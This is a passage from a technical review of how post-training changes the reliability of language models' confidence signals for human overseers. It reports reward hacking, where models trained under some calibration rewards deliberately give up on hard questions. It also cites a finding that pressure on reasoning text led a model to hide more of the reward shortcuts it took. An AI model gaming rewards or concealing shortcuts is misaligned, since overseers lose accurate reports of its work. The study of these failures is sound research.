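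Weakening the ten most important components improved calibration. On one set of factual questions, the best settings cut ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 in the Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.018 in the Llama model. But lowering every stated confidence also reduces an overconfident model's ECE, even if it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. In Llama, the setting with an ECE of 0.018 had a Brier score of 0.161, while a milder setting with an ECE of 0.063 had a better score, 0.146. Accuracy was the same in both, so the stronger setting probably reduced resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

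### Predicting which answers the model will stand by

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated confidence predicts a model's own verdict on its answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, they had Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it answer again.

Stated and token confidence were about equally good at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. But they were not equally good at predicting the model's verdict, as they should have been if both were copies of one internal confidence. Token confidence alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers, token confidence was no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject (0.481). Stated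 confidence reached 0.737, and activations at the line break after the answer did better still.

This supports the separate-judgement explanation, but it is less surprising than it may seem. Rating an answer and saying whether it is correct are nearly the same task, so the two outputs may reflect the same assessment. When the model changed a wrong answer, neither stated nor token confidence predicted whether the new answer would be right, and the line-break activations predicted it only modestly (AUROC 0.614).

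In the smaller Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, the stated number was almost unrelated to whether the models answered or passed, perhaps because it hardly varied. The evidence that stated confidence reflects willingness to commit comes mainly from larger models that stated their confidence by choosing among ten verbal classes and answered without written reasoning.

This makes the model's check of its own answers a weak safeguard for an overseer. Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Because 75.5% of its answers were right to begin with, a "yes" raised the chance that an answer was right only to about 82%, while a "no" meant that it was wrong about 84% of the time. If the model states 95% for the drug dose and then confirms it when asked, the confirmation adds little information, because the 95% already made a confirmation likely, but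 a rejection would be a good reason to stop the dose.

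## What RLHF and later training do to each signal

Training done for other reasons can change every confidence signal. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), often called instruction tuning, in which a base model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then moves the model towards answers people prefer. RLHF does this with a reward model and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Some models then go through RLVR. An overseer normally sees only the finished model, so it helps to know what each stage tends to do to these signals.

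### Token confidence: three results from 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model's token probabilities were less well calibrated after post-training than before. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Llama 2 70B. They suggest this happens because pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs, while reinforcement learning rewards it for putting probability on the preferred answer.

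They also found that stated confidence was often better calibrated in models trained with RLHF. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the probability estimated from repeated samples. But Claude 1's stated confidence had a higher ECE than its sampled probability on two of three question sets. For the chat version of Llama 2, stated confidence had a lower ECE on trivia (0.071 against 0.151) but a worse Brier score after temperature scaling (0.186 against 0.156), so it was probably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

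The third result seems to contradict the first two. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured the token confidence of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model after each stage of training. Instruction tuning generally harmed calibration, and more passes through the data harmed it further. The harm was worse with Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, than with a more varied set written by volunteers. Three rounds of RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model did not make calibration significantly worse.

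These results can all be true because the comparisons start from different points. The GPT-4 comparison covers all of post-training, and Llama 2's chat version had been through both SFT and RLHF, so neither comparison shows how much of the harm came from RLHF alone. Zhu and colleagues separated the stages, but they ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA harmed calibration much less than full training did, so their result doesn't show that RLHF at full scale is harmless. Tian and colleagues' finding is about stated confidence, which can be better calibrated than token confidence regardless of which stage caused the harm.

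### Counting confident errors after each stage

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the damage through a full training sequence. They asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers with a length-normalized token confidence of at least 95%. One of the models was Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after every training stage. The fourth column below, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of confident answers that were wrong.

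| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Error rate among confident answers | Entropy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% | 1.94 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors rose from 63 to 852, but confident right answers also nearly quadrupled. For an overseer who accepts every answer above 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted answers matters more, and it roughly tripled. In the base model, that rate was within the 5% that a 95% threshold implies. After RLVR, about one accepted answer in seven or eight was wrong.

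Here preference training did add to the harm, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. DPO's loss function, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, suggests a reason. In it, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant and $\Delta$ is the margin, or how far training has raised the preferred answer's log probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training keeps pushing the two log probabilities apart, though with less and less force. When Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a Mistral model for eight passes through the data, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Capping the margin kept confident errors at 1,559. This supports their explanation, at least for prolonged training, although the loss is computed on pairs of training answers and doesn't determine what happens on new questions.

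A falling count of confident errors can also be misleading. In another Mistral model, SFT reduced the count from 186 to 13, but the tuned model replied in full sentences, whose ordinary words lowered the average token probability. When the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 80%, the tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

The prompt format explains more of the increase than Huang and colleagues suggest. They tested tuned models both in the usual chat format and with the plain prompt used for the base models.

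| Confident errors | Base model | Tuned model, plain prompt | Tuned model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They attribute most of the increase to the changed weights. By these counts, about half of the total increase remains with a plain prompt for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for LLaMA. Post-training also taught the models to respond to the chat format, so it produced the whole increase. But the same tuned model can have very different token confidence under two prompts, as Kim and Kang also found.

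The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the multiples, because the paper's figures differ between tables. One table gives 97 confident errors for the Mistral base model and another gives 63, on the same number of questions. Instruction tuning also lowers accuracy in one table but raises it in another.

### How a reward model inflates stated confidence

Stated confidence can rise even if nobody sets out to reward it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour confident answers. They took pairs of answers in which one was better, and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the same answer higher with a high score than with a low one, whether it was the better or the worse answer of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse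 answer a high one, the reward models also became much less reliable at picking the better answer.

This preference can turn into overconfidence as follows, with invented numbers for the rewards:

1. **The reward model learns from comparisons.** It learns to score the answer people preferred above the one they rejected. These comparisons rarely include a stated confidence, so the reward model gets little practice at penalizing a high number on a bad answer.
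2. **It adds a bonus for confidence.** Suppose a right answer earns 1.0 and a wrong one 0.2, and stating 9 out of 10 instead of 3 adds 0.3 to either.
3. **The language model tries different replies.** A right answer earns 1.3 with a 9 and 1.0 with a 3. A wrong answer earns 0.5 with a 9 and 0.2 with a 3. The higher number pays in both cases, so the model gains nothing by lowering it when the answer is doubtful.
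4. **Training makes the better-paid replies more likely.** Low numbers become rare. Confidence in wrong answers rises and the numbers bunch together, which harms both calibration and discrimination.

The finished models fit this account. On common-sense questions, two models gave a wide range of confidence scores before preference training (PPO for one, DPO for the other) and mostly high scores afterwards. In further tests on six datasets, PPO generally improved accuracy but worsened both the ECE and the AUROC of stated confidence.

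In the standard PPO runs, the training prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so training could not have rewarded the number directly. More likely, the reward model also gave higher rewards to assured wording in ordinary answers, and the language model carried that habit over when asked for a number. This remains an inference, because Leng and colleagues tested appended scores, not wording.

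The account agrees with the higher ECE of stated confidence that Zhang and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models. Miao and Ungar's steering vectors from base models still worked after tuning, so training seems to change how the model uses its existing direction for stated confidence without replacing that direction. The account is also consistent with what Tian and colleagues found in closed models. RLHF may have made GPT-4's stated confidence worse and still left it better calibrated than the sampled probabilities. Tian and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no earlier version of GPT-4.

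### Why rewarding correct answers concentrates probability

RLVR avoids the biases of a reward model because a program checks each answer. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$, the average reward on a question is

$$J=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)$$

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that maximizing this reward leads to mode collapse, in which all the probability goes to a single correct response. The average reward is a linear function of the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one response has probability 1.

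Ma and colleagues' proposition is stronger than their proof supports. The reward permits collapse but doesn't require it, because splitting the probability equally between two correct responses earns exactly the same reward as always giving one of them. Their appendix shows that any distribution over correct responses is optimal.

The way models learn helps to explain why probability concentrates anyway. For a simple model with one logit $z_y$ per response, the reward changes with each logit at the rate

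$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-J\big)$$

where $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a wrong one has 0.3. The average reward is 0.7. Training pushes the leading response's logit up at a rate of 0.15 and the other correct response's at only 0.06, so the favourite pulls further ahead of an equally good alternative.

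Concentration is not yet overconfidence. A model that always gives a correct response deserves to be certain. The problem arises when the model can't tell which answer is correct. Suppose a group of questions look alike to the model, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the rest. If the model gives A with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

If the model gave A 60% of the time, its token confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its average reward would be only 0.52. Always giving A raises the average to 0.6, so the reward pushes token confidence towards 100% while accuracy stays at 60%. Ma and colleagues add that the same can happen on new questions, because a model's probabilities change gradually between similar questions while the correct answer can change abruptly.

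They also measured the effects of training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The figures below are averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Signal | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
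| Token confidence | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE improved for both signals. Average token confidence on one competition set rose from about 88% to over 98%, but accuracy rose more, which narrowed the gap between them. Ma and colleagues instead emphasize positive calibration error, which covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token confidence, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under their printed formula, this measure cannot exceed ECE, but here it does, so they must have calculated it some other way, and the increase is hard to interpret.

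The loss of discrimination is clearer. AUROC fell on four of the five problem sets for token confidence and on all five for stated confidence, which ended barely better than chance. The model's answers became more accurate, but its stated confidence became almost useless to an overseer deciding which answers to check, and recalibration can't fix that.

### Falling entropy and shrinking gaps

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the concentration of probability lowers it. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared the average log probability per token of right and wrong answers. Before training, right answers generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. After training, both were higher and the gap between them was smaller.

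The researchers tested the link with entropy by changing the training objective. A small entropy penalty made entropy fall faster and increased the model's overconfidence. A bonus kept entropy higher and reduced overconfidence, and a larger bonus reduced it more. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation across finished models. But the researchers did not report ECE or AUROC, and a smaller average gap doesn't always mean worse discrimination. If the spread of the scores shrinks just as much, the scores can still rank answers as well as before. Ma and colleagues reported a lower AUROC in a different Qwen model, which makes a real loss of discrimination more likely.

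A model's reasoning can improve without its entropy falling. When Jin and colleagues adjusted the bonus during training to keep entropy near its original level, accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and passed that of the model trained without the bonus. Two models trained with RLVR may therefore differ greatly in how informative their token probabilities are, and an outside overseer can't choose the training settings.

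### Before the reasoning and after it

The effect of RLVR on token confidence also depends on when the overseer reads it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first imitated a stronger model's correct solutions (SFT), the second received rewards for correct final answers (RLVR), and the third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them (on-policy distillation). The paper's confidence score measures how concentrated the probabilities of the leading tokens are.

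In the original model, this score, taken before any reasoning, predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote with an average AUROC of 0.594. Distillation raised the AUROC to 0.644, SFT lowered it to 0.526, and RLVR lowered it to 0.320. A value that far below 0.5 means the RLVR model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail, so an overseer who used this score to send hard problems elsewhere would mostly send the wrong ones.

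The order was different for finished solutions. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote among the most confident 10%. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Version | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% |

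Only the RLVR model gained more than a trivial amount from confidence. Much of that gain came from one set of 30 competition problems, where accuracy rose by 11 points, or three to four problems. In the distilled model, confidence was informative early in a solution, but towards the end it was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

The RLVR result may not conflict with the narrowing gap that Jin and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues used confidence to choose among solutions to the same problem, while Jin and colleagues compared right and wrong answers across all problems. The studies also used different starting models and confidence formulas. RLVR could make confidence a worse guide to which problems are hard and still leave it useful for choosing among attempts at one problem.

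### Sampling agreement after tuning

If post-training concentrates probability on one answer, repeated samples will agree more often even when that answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues drew ten samples for questions that tuned models had confidently answered wrong. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the same wrong answer persisted in about 68% of cases for Mistral and 72% for Qwen. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones.

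The figure for tuned models probably applies only to answers with a token confidence of at least 95%, since a separate test restricted to those answers gave almost the same result. Answers this probable tend to recur when the model is sampled again, so agreement is of little use for separating correct ones from incorrect ones. Agreement may still work well across all answers, as it did for the tuned Llama model on Wang's financial questions. Among the confident answers, small differences in token confidence still helped somewhat to separate correct from incorrect, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen.

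### What survives inside the model

Post-training appears to change a model's internal representation of truth much less than it changes the outputs. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their SFT and fully instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model simple true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in, and subtracted the average activations for the false statements from those for the true ones. The difference is a truth direction, which can serve as the weights of a probe.

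The directions from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B were very similar. The researchers then applied the base model's probe to the tuned models without retraining it, testing it each time on a type of statement that was not in its training data.

| Statements, fully tuned Llama | Accuracy of the tuned model's own probe | Accuracy of the frozen base probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
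| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The frozen probe did about as well as the new one. The base model's truth direction could also switch a tuned model's verdict between true and false about as effectively as the tuned model's own. But the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request changed a great deal, and the base version had little effect on the fully tuned Llama. This shows that the method can detect a change when there is one, which makes the stability of the truth direction more informative.

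Du and colleagues' result is encouraging for overseers, but it doesn't justify continuing to use an old probe's percentages, because it measures accuracy, which depends only on which side of 50% the probe's output falls. Suppose post-training doubles the logit that a frozen probe computes for every answer. An answer with a logit of 1 moves from 73% to 88%, and one with a logit of −1 moves from 27% to 12%. The probe's yes-or-no decisions and its ranking of answers stay the same, but if its percentages were right before, they are now wrong. Calibration can also fail when the activations don't change, because post-training may change how often the model is right.

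The test also used statements the researchers wrote, while a correctness probe has to classify the model's own answers. A frozen truth probe that still correctly classifies statements about which country a city is in may not detect an error in a drug dose. After any model update, the overseer should test the old probe on fresh labelled answers. The probe needs refitting if its AUROC has dropped, but only recalibration if just its scale has shifted.

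Some evidence suggests that refitting a probe works after preference training. Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate right from wrong answers among those with at least 95% token confidence. The best AUROC was 0.809 for the Mistral base model and 0.804 after ten passes of DPO. The comparison is inexact because the test used 2,000 confident errors and the base model made fewer than 200, so its probe must have used answers from another source. Even without that comparison, the 0.804 result shows that a refitted probe can still find information about correctness in a heavily tuned model.

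The evidence after RLVR is thinner. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on their GRPO model's token probabilities, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.575. Because the classifier did not read activations, its low score is weak evidence about what a probe could find, although they infer from it that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations.

Du and colleagues also looked for the cause of the change in token confidence. They examined entropy neurons, units in the last layer that make the output probabilities sharper or flatter without changing which token comes first, much as a temperature setting does. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so the researchers conclude that these neurons do not explain the change. But they did not compare how strongly the neurons activate, which could still differ after training, and the cause remains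 unknown.

### Guessing when the model does not know

A reward for correctness alone also encourages guessing. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers can counter this by penalizing wrong answers.

An overseer can measure guessing by taking the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model says it is 20% or 99% sure, so a model that guesses often could still have well-calibrated stated confidence. The rate does affect how much an overseer can infer from a model's choice to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses wrong on 60% of the remaining 40, it gives 24 wrong answers and 71% of its answers are right, while a model that guesses wrong on only 5% gives two wrong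 answers and 97% of its answers are right.

### Signal by training stage

Apart from Tian and colleagues' tests, almost all the evidence on training stages comes from open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An overseer should therefore test whether the effects in the table occur in a larger model rather than assume they do.

| Signal | SFT | RLHF or DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Higher ECE in instruction-tuned models than in base models, but SFT's own share is unknown | Scores bunch near the top; ECE and AUROC get worse | ECE can improve as accuracy rises; AUROC falls close to chance |
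| Token confidence | Calibration gets worse, less so with LoRA | Little further harm in a mild test; many more confident errors in a fuller one | More confident errors; a poor guide before reasoning, but useful for choosing among finished solutions |
| Sampling agreement | No separate test | Near chance among very confident answers in tuned models | No direct test, but answers become less varied |
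| Frozen probe | Truth probe keeps its accuracy; calibration unknown | Truth probe keeps its accuracy in fully tuned models; calibration unknown | No test |
| Refitted probe | Truth probe about as accurate as in the base model | Correctness probe still reaches an AUROC of about 0.80 | No test on activations |

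## What happens when stated confidence is itself rewarded

RLVR can leave a model's stated confidence almost useless for finding wrong answers, and its reward ignores that confidence. Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence during training and make the reward depend on it. This can make stated confidence much more useful to an overseer, but a badly designed reward teaches the model to give up on hard questions. A single constant in the reward can determine which happens.

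### Rewards that favour the true probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper, like the Brier score, if every other report does worse. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

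The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the squared term is zero only when $c=p$.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), its expected value is $p+(1-2p)c$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. When $p$ is 60%, this falls as $c$ rises, so the best report is 100%, and when $p$ is 40%, the best report is 0%.

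The logarithmic score for a stated confidence $c$ is $\ln c$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong. It is strictly proper but has no lower limit. A wrong answer stated with 99.9% confidence receives a penalty of 6.9, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

### Why doubling the penalty backfires

A scoring rule on its own gives a model no reason to answer well. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% each time has a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add the Brier penalty to the usual reward for correctness, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With $y=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

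$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

A right answer stated at 95% gets a reward of 0.998, a wrong one stated at 95% gets −0.903, and a wrong one stated at 0% gets zero. If a model has probability $p$ of being right and honestly states its confidence as $c=p$, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This is positive for any $p$ above zero and grows with $p$, so the model always expects more reward from trying to answer correctly than from giving a wrong answer at 0%.

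That guarantee depends on the size of the penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied rewards under which a model gains by answering wrongly on purpose, or by declining, so that its low confidence is accurate. They call this confidence reward hacking. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the honest model's expected reward becomes

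$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | With Brier penalty | With doubled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under all three rewards. At $p=0.3$, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.09 under the single penalty but −0.12 under the doubled one, which is worse than answering wrongly on purpose. Under the doubled penalty, stating the true probability is still the best choice when attempting a question, but some questions are no longer worth attempting. Below $p=0.25$, the doubled penalty also discourages improvement, since raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% lowers the expected reward from −0.08 to −0.12.

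The logarithmic score is worse in this respect. Added at full strength to a correctness reward, it makes honest attempts unprofitable below about 65%.

A developer can test a proposed reward for this flaw without training a model. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer stated at confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. If a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right, $p$, then that expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. In a sensible scheme $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, so this gap is smallest at $p=0$. Greater accuracy therefore always raises the expected reward if a right answer stated at 0% gets at least as much reward as a wrong one stated at 0%. The single penalty passes this test because both answers get 0, but the doubled penalty fails because the right answer gets −1 and the wrong one 0.

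### Models that gave up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model under these rewards. In one task, the model answered questions about a set of passages from which the researchers had removed two at random, so the evidence for some questions was missing. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
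| Correctness with Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Rewarding calibration alone destroyed accuracy on this dataset and the three others. With the doubled penalty, the model lost 16% of its accuracy on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the arithmetic, since hard questions are more often below the break-even point. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

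A model with an incentive to give up won't always do so. On one collection of advanced mathematics problems, the doubled penalty cut accuracy at every difficulty level, from between 39% and 53% to almost zero. It made almost no difference on another mathematics set, even though the success rate on that set's hard problems was only 32%, or on the passage questions with nothing removed. Tan and colleagues leave the reason open. The damage occurred on the two datasets where the correctness-only model got roughly half the questions or fewer right. A model would gain by giving up on every question in those datasets, even if it couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones, whereas a model that is usually right gains only if it can pick out the questions it will probably fail.

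A model can fail this way without making a false report, because 0% is the right confidence for the answer "Unknown". An overseer who looked only at calibration would see an excellent score, so any test of a model trained this way also has to measure how often its answers are correct.

A reward can favor honest confidence and still weaken the incentive to attempt an answer. Tan and colleagues designed one that punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. For a stated confidence $c$, it gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077 and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038, while under the Brier penalty either error lowers it by 0.04. That asymmetry would suit an overseer of drug doses. But an attempt with a 30% chance of being right earns only 0.05 on average, even when the model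 states its confidence honestly, and on the advanced mathematics problems accuracy at medium difficulty was 23%, against 39% for the model rewarded only for correctness. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under their safe schemes as largely unchanged, which is mostly true but does not fit this result.

### Training pressure that reduced disclosure

A reward can also make a model's report less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example of this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run, separate from any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The example concerns reasoning text rather than confidence scores.

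During the run, signs of shortcuts (ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended) in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the training signal, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

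The Brier penalty depends on whether the answer was right, so a model can't reduce it by hiding its doubts. Pressure on written reasoning differs because it can penalize a model for admitting a shortcut even when the admission is true, and the model can avoid that penalty by leaving the admission out.

### What RLCR gained

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen base model on questions about passages, again with some of the evidence missing. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer and an analysis of its own uncertainty, then stated its confidence as a number. Its accuracy was 62.1%, close to the 63.0% of a model trained only for correctness. The table compares its stated confidence with several signals from the correctness-only model, on the training task and six other question sets.

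| Signal | AUROC, same task | ECE, same task | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only model, token confidence | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness-only model, probe on the last layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness-only model, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
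| RLCR model, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

An overseer with labelled answers could get much of the fall in ECE, from 0.37 to 0.03, by recalibrating, so the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is more valuable. However, the correctness-only model's token confidence ranked answers slightly better on the training task. RLCR's clearest advantage is on unfamiliar tasks, where it ranked answers better than every alternative in the table, including a classifier built from a second full-sized language model. But its ECE on those tasks was 0.21, which is too high for an overseer to take the percentages literally.

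The probe's poor performance is weak evidence against probes in general, because Damani and colleagues probed only the last layer. Probes on other reasoning models worked best at much earlier layers.

RLCR reduced expected calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained to imitate another model's uncertainty analyses was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply. Damani and colleagues suspect the imitation stage erased some of what the model had learned.

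### The same reward, seen from the overseer's side

The single Brier penalty can also be derived by asking how useful a stated confidence is to overseers who tolerate different amounts of error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold $t$. Ghosh and colleagues deducted two points for a mistake, which is the case $t=2/3$.

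Wu and colleagues first put the threshold in the prompt and varied it from question to question during training. But the model declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold was, and too often even when the prompt permitted any amount of risk.

They then had the model state a confidence $c$ and left the decision to a simple rule that accepts the answer if $c$ is at least $t$. To keep the penalties bounded, they rescaled the quiz so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a declined one $2t-1$. The reward for a stated confidence is its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a right answer this is

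$$\int_0^c 1\,dt+\int_c^1(2t-1)\,dt=2c-c^2$$

and for a wrong answer it is $-c^2$. These are exactly the RLCR rewards, since $1-(1-c)^2=2c-c^2$. A model trained with the single Brier penalty is therefore learning to serve a population of overseers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

Real overseers' thresholds aren't spread evenly. A hospital, for example, may care only about what happens above 95%. Weighting the thresholds differently gives a different reward, and Tan and colleagues prove that all such rewards avoid confidence reward hacking as long as no threshold has a negative weight. Wu and colleagues tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 100%, which yields a bounded version of the logarithmic score.

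Researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. They then measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when they accepted only answers above a confidence threshold, compared with accepting every answer, and averaged the result over all thresholds. On hard competition problems, the logarithm of this improvement was 0.806 for the Qwen model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio rose by a factor of 2.2 for the Qwen model and 1.2 for GPT-5. Each model is compared with its own starting point, so the measure does not show which model gives more right answers. The Qwen model had also been trained on this kind of problem and to report its confidence in this way. On a set of factual questions it had not trained on, its calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison models date from 2025.

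### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

In RLCR, one reward applies to the whole response, so a penalty for inaccurate stated confidence also changes how the model reasons. Ma and colleagues argue that this puts accuracy and calibration in conflict. Responses with higher confidence tend to be right more often, so an overconfident model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer of them, but it will then be right less often too. This argument is compatible with the proof that trying to answer correctly always increases reward under RLCR, because the proof concerns the best possible policy and the argument concerns the steps a model takes to reach it. However, their derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence. Raising accuracy also closes the gap between the two, so the conflict is less general than they state.

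Their remedy applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward only to the tokens of the stated number. This also removes the direct incentive for confidence reward hacking, because spoiling an answer no longer produces any reward for the answer tokens.

On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained this way reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues merged the two rewards but kept the other parts of their method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

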